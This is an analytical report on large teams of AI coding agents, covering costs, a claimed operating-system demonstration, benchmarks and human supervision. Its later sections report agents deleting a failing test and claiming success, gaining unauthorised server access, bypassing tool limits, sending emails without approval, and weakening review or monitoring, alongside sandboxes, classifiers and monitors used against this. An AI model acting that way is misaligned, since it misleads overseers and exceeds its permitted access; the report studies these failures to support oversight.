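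The formula leaves out the time that agents spend coordinating. Suppose one agent would need 2,000 hours for a job, 100 of them sequential, and each agent on a team adds six minutes of sequential work for the lead over the whole run. A team of 100 would take 129 hours (100 sequential + 19 parallel + 10 coordinating), and a team of 1,000 would take about 202 (100 + 1.9 + 100). The fastest team would have about 140 agents, and adding more would slow the job down.

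The cost of a large team depends on which agents talk to each other. According to *Claude Code Swarms*, ordinary subagents in Claude Code report only to the agent that started them. A lead with 999 subagents has 999 lines of communication, but 1,000 agents that can all talk to each other have 499,500. If each agent sent every other agent a 200-token note every hour, the team would read about 200 million tokens an hour. At $8 per million tokens, that would cost $1,600 an hour, or about $307,000 over eight days. If only the lead read the notes, reading them would cost $1.60 an hour.

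People often hold long meetings to agree on a direction before they start work, but Anthropic observes that for agents, passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it. A lead agent that needs 3,000 tokens to explain a ten-line repair should probably make the repair itself.

Rereading the same text also adds to the cost of running agents. A language model doesn't remember earlier turns, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time the model chooses an action. In a test by the database company Upstash, agents looking things up in documentation used 80,000 to 140,000 tokens per query, of which the model wrote only 1,000 to 3,000.

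Suppose an agent's conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, 500 of which the agent writes. After 200 turns, the conversation is 400,000 tokens long, but the agent has read about 40 million tokens in total. At the full input price, reading them would cost about $320, while the 100,000 tokens it wrote would cost $4.

Caching removes most of this expense. The provider keeps the processed form of the earlier conversation, and reusing it costs only $0.20 per million tokens, one-fortieth of the normal price. In the same example, reading would cost about $11, still nearly three times as much as writing. The saving depends on how developers run the agents. For instance, Anthropic warns that changing an agent's effort level mid-conversation can start the cache over, unless the developer uses a special setting.

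Running a team can itself become a large project. Yegge (2026), in *Fences, not Sandboxes*, describes 50 to 60 agents, directed by instances of Fable 5, that develop and operate an online game called Wyvern. After finding that the agents added features faster than the players wanted, Yegge moved 80% of the token spending to quality, throughput and upkeep. Within ten weeks, the software that organises the agents had grown to about 600,000 lines, half as many as the game has.

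### Experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's August report on multiagent systems compares how well coordinated and independent agents found security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The 45 coordinated agents, which ran Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings. They found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens.

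The threefold difference in cost per flaw overstates the team's saving, because the independent agents had instructions to search the core code and about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the cost per flaw to be about the same. The team had the advantage of being able to choose better places to search, and some of its agents built tools or specialised in one kind of flaw. The two groups had only 12 findings in common, so a developer who wants to find as many flaws as possible has a reason to use both.

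Searching for flaws is easy to share among agents because one that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were bad because the controls were confusing and the pace didn't suit human players. With 80 agents, Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared code and still merged reliably.

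Making one agent the chief executive and having it assign work to the others made little difference. This suggests that a lead agent is not enough to make a team work. But there is no test for whether a game is enjoyable, and Anthropic attributes the poor results partly to the models' taste. The agents building the operating system could at least check whether it started, and their lead was a newer model.

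Groups can also do worse than one agent when each member knows only part of what matters. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If the relevant code fits in one context window, dividing it among several agents may therefore lose information for no benefit.

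Agents that share equipment can also flood it with requests. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents sent automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A thousand agents that needed the same test laptop could flood it too unless the harness gave them turns.

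*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents to a single agent, called a coordinator, that served everyone. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight, but their shared token budget was too small to run them all. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. A team with one agent per researcher achieved 30% when the agents could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents did nothing. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

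These agents had different users and no common goal, while everyone on the operating system team was working on the same product. A team with one goal would therefore probably lose less than the comparison suggests. The remedies are more relevant, because they supply what such a team should already have. Adding a lead improved the team's results at every size. With four or eight users, a lead told to rank jobs by value even beat the coordinator, though not in the largest teams.

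In another environment, which more closely resembles a software project, four agents each had to repair and merge a change before a release, but the automatic tests were too slow for all four to finish. The Opus 5 team merged 81% of the value of the best plan, against 92% for the coordinator. When a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities, and the lead dropped the last change at the start, the figure rose to 97%. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead, so in this case clear priorities mattered more than having an agent in charge.

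Paliskara and colleagues also cite evidence on teams that do share a goal. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 260 agent configurations and found that coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks. Xu and colleagues (2026) found that one agent often matches a group of agents that all use the same model.

In an early review of Fable 5.2, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer also recommends using one agent to build software. This makes sense for most programs, because one agent can fit the whole program in its context window. At about ten tokens per line, 50,000 lines of code take up only half of a million-token window.

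Fable 5.2 tends to start more subagents than a task needs, so the size of the operating system team is weak evidence that the job required that many agents. Anthropic advises developers to set expectations for subagents. Developers could also save money without shrinking the team by running subagents at low effort, where Fable 5.2 scored close to what Fable 5.1 achieved at higher settings.

### Jobs that suit a team

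Large teams have done best when the work divides into many parts and a computer can check each part quickly. The second Fermat proof met both conditions, and Martin and colleagues chose the task partly because the proof divides well. At $40 per million output tokens, the team's roughly 2 billion tokens would cost about $80,000. The first proof used three times as many, which would cost about $240,000. The second team was both larger and cheaper, but it had other advantages besides its size.

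Smaller groups can also succeed with formal proofs. Anthropic reports that agents on three personal Claude Max subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a larger project, in which three engineers coordinated parallel agents, and mathematicians reviewed the key statements. The agents' first version had about 3.2 million lines. Subscriptions and servers cost about $25,000, which doesn't appear to include pay for people who had been preparing since May.

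A team also helps when a task requires more reading than one context window can hold. In 2025, The Decoder reported on a research system in which a Claude Opus 4 lead sent Sonnet 4 subagents to search for information. In Anthropic's tests, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. However, such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

The subagents can be cheaper models. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, a Fable 5 lead with Sonnet 5 subagents reached 96% of the score of one model used throughout, at 46% of the cost, according to the website claudefa.st. Each problem required reading about 31 million tokens. On smaller tasks, according to the site, dividing the work can cost more than leaving it to one model.

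The number of agents a project can use can change as the work proceeds. All 16 agents working on Anthropic's C compiler had plenty to do while the test suites still contained many separate failures. But compiling Linux was effectively one large task, and the agents got stuck on the same bug.

Developing an operating system involves similar stages. At first, the boot loader and kernel core are small and closely connected, and Fable 5 wrote a basic kernel in 38 minutes without a large team. Once the interfaces are stable, many agents can write drivers, review code and test thousands of boots at once. Near the end, a fault that stops the laptop from booting may leave most of them with nothing useful to do. A sensible lead would use a few agents on the first day, perhaps hundreds in the middle, and fewer again for the last repairs.

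### What the operating system may have cost

Anthropic has not published a cost for the run, so any estimate has to come from comparisons. In the second Fermat run, each agent wrote about 2 million tokens in 28.7 hours, averaging about 19 tokens per second. At list price, that output costs $2.79 per agent-hour.

The table applies this rate to eight days of work. The figures are illustrative and cover only the tokens that the agents wrote.

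| Average number of agents at work | Agent-hours | Output tokens | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 (1,000 agents for an hour each) | 1,000 | 70 million | $2,800 |
| 100 | 19,200 | 1.3 billion | $54,000 |
| 1,000 | 192,000 | 13.4 billion | $535,000 |

The cost varies by a factor of nearly 200, depending only on what "more than 1,000 agents" means. The rate at which agents write is also uncertain, because they write less if they spend much of their time waiting for a compiler or an emulator and may write more if they produce long programs.

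The table leaves out everything the agents read. In Cursor's browser project, one group of agents read about 25 tokens for each token they wrote. At that ratio, 1,000 agents working for all eight days would read about 335 billion tokens. This would add $67,000 if every token came from the cache and $2.7 million if none did, bringing the total to between $600,000 and $3.2 million. With an average of 100 agents, the total would be a tenth as much.

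The compiler project suggests that most of a project's cost can come from the tokens its agents read. Its agents wrote 140 million tokens, which would cost $3,500 at $25 per million, a typical price for Opus output. The whole project cost almost $20,000, nearly six times as much.

A research project gives a higher estimate. The website Claw Times reports that nine Opus 4.6 agents worked on an alignment problem for five days and used $18,000 of computing, or about $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, 192,000 agent-hours would cost $4.2 million. But the $18,000 may have included experiments that the agents ran, and building an operating system wouldn't necessarily require as much computing.

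Yegge's spending points to the lower end. His 50 to 60 agents use about $4,000 worth of tokens a day at list price, or $67 to $80 per agent. At that rate, a thousand agents would cost between $530,000 and $640,000 for eight days, including the tokens they read. But Yegge's agents are probably idle for part of the day, and some run on cheaper models than Fable 5.

Yegge's tokens would cost about $122,000 a month at list price, but he pays about $5,000 for 21 Claude Max subscriptions, plus $25,000 for the computer that runs the agents. He calls this "sanctioned cheating" and doubts that a company would pay the full price. Anthropic doesn't pay list price for its own models either. It pays for the computers and electricity, and it gives up income if customers could have used the same capacity.

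Besides tokens, the costs would include a virtual machine for each agent, the shared database, emulators, test laptops, and pay for the engineers who built the harness and watched the run. Failed attempts could cost more than all of these. If the team needed two full attempts before the one that worked, the token bill would be three times as high.

Whether this is expensive depends on the alternative. SerenityOS had a similar list of parts after about a year. A year's work by an experienced systems programmer might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which is more than the output of 100 agents over eight days but less than that of 1,000. At the higher estimates, a company would mainly be buying time. A prototype in eight days instead of a year could be worth millions to a company with a product to launch, but much less to one that could wait a few months while ten agents did the work.

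## What does one demonstration prove about long autonomous software work?

A company that hoped to save a year of programming this way would first need to know whether Fable 5.2 could do the same with the company's own software. The demonstration supports that conclusion only if four premises are true:

1. The operating system works as shown.
2. People contributed little after the first request.
3. The run is typical of what the model achieves.
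4. Building an operating system resembles other software work.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41% (0.8^4). But the conclusion could be true even if one premise were false. For example, an engineer might have helped a lot with this project even if the model could have finished it without that help. Results on other tasks are more direct evidence of the model's ability.

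### Does the system work as shown?

The demonstration very probably proves, in a narrow sense, that Claude Fable 5.2 agents can build an operating system from scratch. Anthropic's claim is plausible because earlier models had already built VibeOS, which has many similar features, and faking the result would have been a large risk for little gain.

A larger worry is that some features only look finished. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a freelance design job in which a client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge had to open the 3D file to discover this. Someone watching a video of an operating system can't make a similar check, because they can't open anything.

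Published source code would let outsiders build the system and look for temporary code that the agents never replaced. Even without the source, a disk image would let them start the system on other laptops, cut the power while it was saving a file, and see what survived.

### How much did people contribute?

Anthropic has said only that an engineer set the task. The second Fermat run lasted over a day without a researcher steering it, which makes an eight-day run without steering plausible.

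The engineer's contribution also matters. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes several projects that show how much can depend on a few sentences from the user. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, used the model before its release. In one project, a single prompt was enough for Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, though Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colour of each key and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

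Another project needed more help. Mollick asked for a fun and engaging recreation of a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, with 15 weeks of web pages and tests. When Mollick complained, the model made a children's game about ringing bells, so Mollick had to explain again. The finished site covers 35 major works, and Mollick thinks it would have taken people months to build. The model made each correction in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed out the problem.

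Mollick did almost none of the work on that site, measured in hours, but it would have failed without his complaints. An engineer who looked at the operating system for ten minutes each morning could have had a similar influence. Full logs would show whether one did. Anthropic could also run the project again with the same request and no later messages.

### Is the run typical?

Because companies choose what they demonstrate, one successful project is compatible with a low success rate. If Fable 5.2 succeeded at only one in ten projects of this size, Anthropic would have had a 65% chance of at least one success from ten different projects (1 − 0.9^10) and an 88% chance from 20.

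The launch post describes other successes, including software migrations that Anthropic calls "otherwise-infeasible" for its engineers. Several successes in different fields are harder to explain by luck than one, but Anthropic chose these examples too, and it hasn't published how many projects failed.

Repeated runs would be much better evidence. If Anthropic announced ten runs in advance and all ten produced a working system, outsiders could be 95% confident that the true success rate was above 74% (0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74). A single success, even one announced in advance, would only show at the same confidence that the rate was above 5%. Ten runs would be expensive at the prices estimated for this one, so most evidence about typical performance comes from smaller tasks.

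### Results on fixed sets of tasks

A benchmark reduces the selection problem because its tasks are fixed in advance and failures count toward the score. Anthropic published these scores for Fable 5.2, its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | What it measures | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | programming to the standard of a real project | 49.1% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
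| FrontierSWE v2 | software engineering by agents | 69.9% | 56.3% | 65.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | paid freelance projects in many fields | 41.3% | 17.9% | 20.8% |

On each test, Fable 5.2 closed roughly a quarter to a third of the gap between its predecessor's score and 100%. These gains make it unlikely that the operating system was a fluke from a model that had otherwise barely improved. Anthropic also chose which benchmarks to publish, but its list includes some that other models lead, such as AutomationBench, a test of business workflows on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

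A model that can direct the building of an operating system still failed 58.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The index uses real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. A project counts as a success only if judges find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's, so nearly finished work counts as a failure. An earlier model, Fable 5, redesigned an engagement ring around a differently cut stone much better than previous models had. But the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety judged that the ring would not be accepted as finished work.

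Many of the projects also require an agent to operate professional design programs through the screen, which agents still do poorly. The models the Center tested still could not do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. Agents also tend to overrate their own work, so the Center added a second agent that criticises each result as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision.

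These difficulties affect work on an operating system less. Agents write a kernel as text, and a test can show within seconds that it doesn't boot. The failed freelance projects are better evidence about remote work in general than about programming.

The Center found that its automated judge overestimated the success rates of two new models by a factor of two to three, though it ranked the models correctly. Anthropic doesn't specify on its product page who judged Fable 5.2's projects. If an automated judge did, the rise from 17.9% to 41.3% would still suggest a better model, but the size of the rise would be less certain.

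### Results on real work

Benchmarks can overstate what models can do at work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons. Many benchmarks compare models with earlier models instead of with people, many include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Hong and colleagues work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They gave models jobs that Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of human work.

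In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the requirements met. This is less useful than it sounds, because a person still has to find out which requirements were not met. Epoch tested six models in November, including Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. But the tasks, such as graphic design and research planning, have little in common with writing drivers, so the result is mainly evidence against generalizing from the demonstration to work outside software.

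Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report another outside test in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, with 206 tasks in 11 technical and professional fields, including software engineering, chip design, law and finance. They describe Fable 5.2 as "smart but expensive". They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering, so a model's overall rank is a poor guide to how well it would handle a large programming project.

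### METR's assessment

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic included METR's summary in the system card, its report on the model's capabilities and safety. METR (2026) found the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

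The first finding rests mainly on the model's performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic, gathered through a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR wrote the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evidence is more independent than a launch video, but Anthropic supplied a good part of it.

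The operating system fits the limit to verifiable tasks fairly well, although a computer can't easily check whether the windows are pleasant to use or whether another programmer could understand the code.

METR's observations date from September. In early November, it published a broader assessment based on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to three times as fast. That estimate includes the work of Anthropic's researchers, so it doesn't measure how long agents can work without them.

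### What a time horizon measures

METR is best known for the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Researchers first collect tasks and find out how long each takes a skilled person. The model then tries the tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures. A common form is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

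A model's time horizon is measured by how long its tasks would take a person. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) gives the example of Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours meant that it could solve problems that take a person about 12 hours, however long the model itself ran. By the same reasoning, the agents' eight days of work don't give Fable 5.2 an eight-day horizon.

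Suppose the operating system would have taken one person 2,000 hours, or about a year. It might seem to follow that the horizon is at least 2,000 hours, but a single success can't show this. If the chance of success falls from 50% to 20% when a task becomes five times as long, a model with an 80-hour horizon would succeed at a 2,000-hour project about 6% of the time. A company that tried ten such projects would have about a 45% chance of at least one success. (These numbers are illustrative, and a team with many agents may do better than the single agent that such tests usually involve.)

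Time horizons have become hard to measure for the strongest models. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. Researchers need tasks that a model fails about half the time to locate its horizon. Mythos 5.2 is stronger, so measuring its horizon presumably requires harder tasks. These are expensive to make because someone has to spend weeks working on each one to measure how long it takes. METR still judged Mythos 5 unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks.

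For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. As METR's tasks become too easy for the models, it depends more on information from the companies it assesses.

The method also relies on tasks getting harder for AI as they take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that this isn't true of freelance work, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with human time. It is true in some fields, such as programming, so a time horizon for Fable 5.2 would be of some use to a software company but little use to an animation studio.

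METR (2026) has proposed measuring an expenditure horizon instead of a time horizon. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. This measure accounts for partial success and the cost of the agent's tokens and experiments, which the time horizon leaves out.

In a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. It spent more than $10,000 on agent runs and found expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured them again, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements. All of these models are older than Fable 5.2.

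Agents that beat people on a $1,000 budget often don't beat them on a $10,000 budget, even though the larger budget would pay for ten $1,000 attempts. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and further spending is wasted once those are gone. The same could happen to a team of agents building an operating system, so eight days of rapid progress don't guarantee as much progress in the next eight.

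### Does an operating system resemble other software?

Operating systems are unusually well documented. The Linux source code is public, and university courses teach with small, complete kernels such as MIT's xv6. A model trained on this material may be able to write much of a kernel from memory. METR had a similar concern about the speedrun, because if a developer had trained its agent on the problem, the agent would seem more capable than it was. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed whether it trains its agents on the problem.

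Memorized code can't account for the whole result unless the agents copied one entire system. If they took a scheduler from one source and a window system from another, the two would have different interfaces and rules for locking shared data. The agents would have had to make them work together, and no textbook describes the faults that exist only in that combination. Still, SerenityOS is public and has similar parts, so a close imitation is possible. Comparing their code with existing systems would show how much the agents borrowed.

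Much ordinary software is well documented too, including online shops, booking systems and accounting tools. The objection matters more for a program whose rules exist only inside one company, such as an invoicing system that rounds tax differently for one old customer. Mollick's keyboard project is encouraging here because Fable 5.2 worked out undocumented behaviour by reading code, though for a very small device.

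A new prototype also has no users, no old data and no other programs that depend on it. Suppose the agents decided on the fifth day to make every file record longer. They could change the code, erase the test disk and continue. If 10,000 people had stored their documents in the old format, the agents would need a program that could convert each disk and recover if the power failed halfway. Professional programmers spend much of their time on changes like this. The Bun port and the agents that maintain the game Spawn show that models can make some of them, but that evidence doesn't come from the operating system.

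Programmers also usually have more to find out than they would when building an operating system. A request for an operating system already implies a kernel, drivers, files and probably windows, while most customers want something less familiar and can't fully describe it at the start. Models still seem weak at this. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choose poorly which measures of success to focus on. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how novel a small variation on existing work was. The same system card passage, quoted by Mowshowitz, also calls the model highly capable at literature review and computational analysis.

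Mollick describes the same unevenness as "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He defines AGI here as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this standard, and that its remaining failures are more often lapses of taste and judgement than simple errors. Such lapses have fewer chances to do damage in an operating system, because its developers can settle many questions by following a standard or running a test.

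Other users also report that the model's advantage depends on the job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds it not noticeably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and worse for editing text. Mowshowitz recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks, and considers the Remote Labor Index result enough to show that it can do work that was previously impossible for AI. This fits the demonstration, which was a long technical project with a recognisable goal. A company with similar projects has more reason to expect a similar result than one whose customers often change their requirements.

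None of these trials covers what happens over months. Mollick came close by asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments and began to schedule the work. Mollick was impressed by the plan but stopped the trial before the business opened, partly out of concern that customers would pay and get nothing good in return. Some of the infrastructure the model had counted on did not exist yet.

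For the operating system, the equivalent would be several months of maintenance with outside users. The agents would have to fix reported faults, support new laptops and deliver updates without losing anyone's files. Testers could record how often updates broke working features, as happened late in Carlini's compiler project, and whether each change used more tokens as the code grew.

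## How can people supervise work on this scale?

A careful reviewer who reads 300 lines of code an hour would need about 333 hours, or just over eight working weeks, to read 100,000 lines. Carlini's 16 agents wrote that much in two weeks. The same reviewer would need about 15 months to read the Rust version of Bun and more than 20 years to read the first Fermat proof. The agents that built the operating system could easily have written more in eight days than a person can read in a year.

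Reading everything the agents wrote, not just the finished code, would take far longer. The agents in the second Fermat run wrote about 2 billion tokens. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, or roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, reading them all would take 100,000 hours.

More reviewers would help only up to a point. Forty-two people could read 100,000 lines in one working day, but each would know only about 2,400 of them, and many of the worst faults in an operating system come from two parts written with different assumptions.

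### What people can check instead

The design and the interfaces are short enough for people to read in full. If an operating system had 50 interfaces of 40 lines each, one person could read them all in about seven hours. Mistakes in an interface spread to the code that uses it, so reading the interfaces probably prevents more faults than spending the same time on ordinary code.

The tests are longer, but a reviewer can start with a list of what they check and look for gaps. Changes to existing tests deserve separate attention. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to convert a set of tests. It deleted a failing test, then reported that it had converted the whole set. Someone who read only the final report would have had no reason to doubt it, but a list of deleted tests would have quickly revealed the deletion.

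Random samples can give a fair idea of the overall quality. If a serious problem affects 1% of the files, a reviewer who reads 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling is a poor way to find a single dangerous fault, though. If one system call lacks a check, a reviewer who reads a random 5% of the code has only a 5% chance of reading the faulty code.

People should read all the code where a single fault can do the most harm. In an operating system, this is mainly the kernel, which can read and change everything on the machine. A fault in it may expose passwords, documents and everything the user types. Disk encryption doesn't help while the machine is running, because the kernel has the encryption key.

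The amount of such code depends on the design. Suiche calls the kernel that Fable 5 wrote in 38 minutes a "TCB core", where TCB stands for trusted computing base, the part of a system that has to be correct for the rest to be secure. The kernel has about 5,100 lines, which a person could read in 17 hours. But if the drivers run inside the kernel, as most of Linux's do, they belong to the trusted part too. Some systems, including Redox, run most drivers as ordinary programs with limited rights. This can make the system slower, but people have much less code to read line by line. An engineer who told a team of agents to use this design from the start could save months of review.

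### Who answers for a security fault?

A model can't pay compensation or appear in court, so responsibility falls on the people and companies that release or use its code. Software licences usually exclude as much liability as the law allows. The European Union has narrowed that protection with a revised Product Liability Directive, which was due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product whether a person or a model wrote the code, and consumers who suffer certain kinds of harm, including loss of personal data, don't have to prove that the maker was negligent.

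Inside a company, it is often less clear who is responsible. At the company that makes the game Spawn, an alert starts or wakes an agent that "owns the incident", according to a passage Willison quotes. The agent can find and repair the fault, but the company still has to answer to its players. A company could make a person responsible for each part of a program, but if that person hasn't read the code, their approval means only that they accept the risk.

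These questions matter little in practice for the Fable 5.2 system yet, because it is a prototype with no known outside users. No outside security review of it has appeared. If Anthropic released it, reviewers would probably begin with the kernel's system calls, the network code and the installer.

### Unwanted actions during the work

Reading the finished code would not reveal everything the agents did while writing it. An agent with access to the internet, an email account or a company's servers can do harm that leaves no trace in the code.

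In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting at data that required a token or a fee
- working around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It found minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour much less severe than incidents it had reported earlier. The headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) makes the cases sound worse, because "break into" may be fair for running commands on a server but not for sending a form by mistake.

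The earlier incidents were more serious. In four cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In a preliminary analysis, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to motivated reasoning, since the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents similarly broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

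All of these evaluations asked models to attack computers, and Anthropic's ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Agents that build an operating system have much less reason to touch anyone else's machine. But the October cases also came from other evaluations and everyday internal use, and ordinary office work can go wrong too. Matt Shumer's early review of Fable 5.2 reports that the model sent emails without approval while trying to be helpful.

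Zhang's study, from the AI research organisation Transluce, estimates how often coding agents misbehave in normal use. A language model judged about 8,600 real sessions against detailed criteria. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions included a severe case of an agent weakening review or monitoring without permission, and 1.8% included severe overselling of results. "Severe" meant that the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

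The difference matters for a large team. If an eight-day project takes 10,000 sessions, agents would seriously weaken review in about 190 of them at the public rate. At Transluce's rate, the number would probably be eight or fewer and might be zero, because finding no cases in 3,671 sessions suggests a true rate below about 0.08%. The study doesn't show whether the gap comes from the models, the tasks or the people giving instructions, so a project with 1,000 agents would need to measure its own rate.

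### Isolation, checks and later review

The second Fermat run had three protections. The agents worked in sandboxes. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. A separate monitor later reviewed each of the team's actions. Martin and colleagues used several layers because no single one is enough to contain a team of agents.

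Anthropic does not appear to have said whether the operating system team worked under the same measures. In August, it reported using sandboxes or automatic checks for its most autonomous internal agents and extending later review to most other internal use. The operating system run, which involved more than 1,000 agents over eight days, presumably fell under one of these policies, but that is an inference from the company's general practice.

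Isolation is the simplest of the three to rely on, because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether an action is harmful. The Fermat agents and Carlini's compiler team both managed without the internet, and a team building an operating system could too if it had a compiler, an emulator and the hardware documentation on its own machines. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings.

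Isolation still fails if someone misconfigures it. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. It also asks them to state the sandbox's limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An agent that discovers a claim is false may start to doubt what else is real, while an instruction still applies if the internet connection turns out to be open.

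Later review can cover a huge number of actions, but only if models do most of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that were flagged. A person who spent one minute on each of those would need about 77 working years. The wider scan found nothing else as serious, but later review can't prevent the incidents it finds. The fourth incident happened in January and was discovered only in August.

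People don't always act on warnings either. Anthropic reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group of agents may lack safety properties that each of its members has. For instance, every agent might accept correction, but the group might still be hard to correct because the others carry on with the old plan after one is corrected. A supervisor who wants to stop or redirect 1,000 agents needs a way to reach all of them, including those that start later from old notes.

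### The cost of too much caution

Supervision can also slow the work until the team is of little use. If 1,000 agents each asked for approval once an hour, people would have to answer 24,000 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, that would take 25 people a full eight-hour shift. These reviewers would probably stop reading closely. Claude Code users seem to do the same, since Anthropic reports that they approve about 93% of the requests they see.

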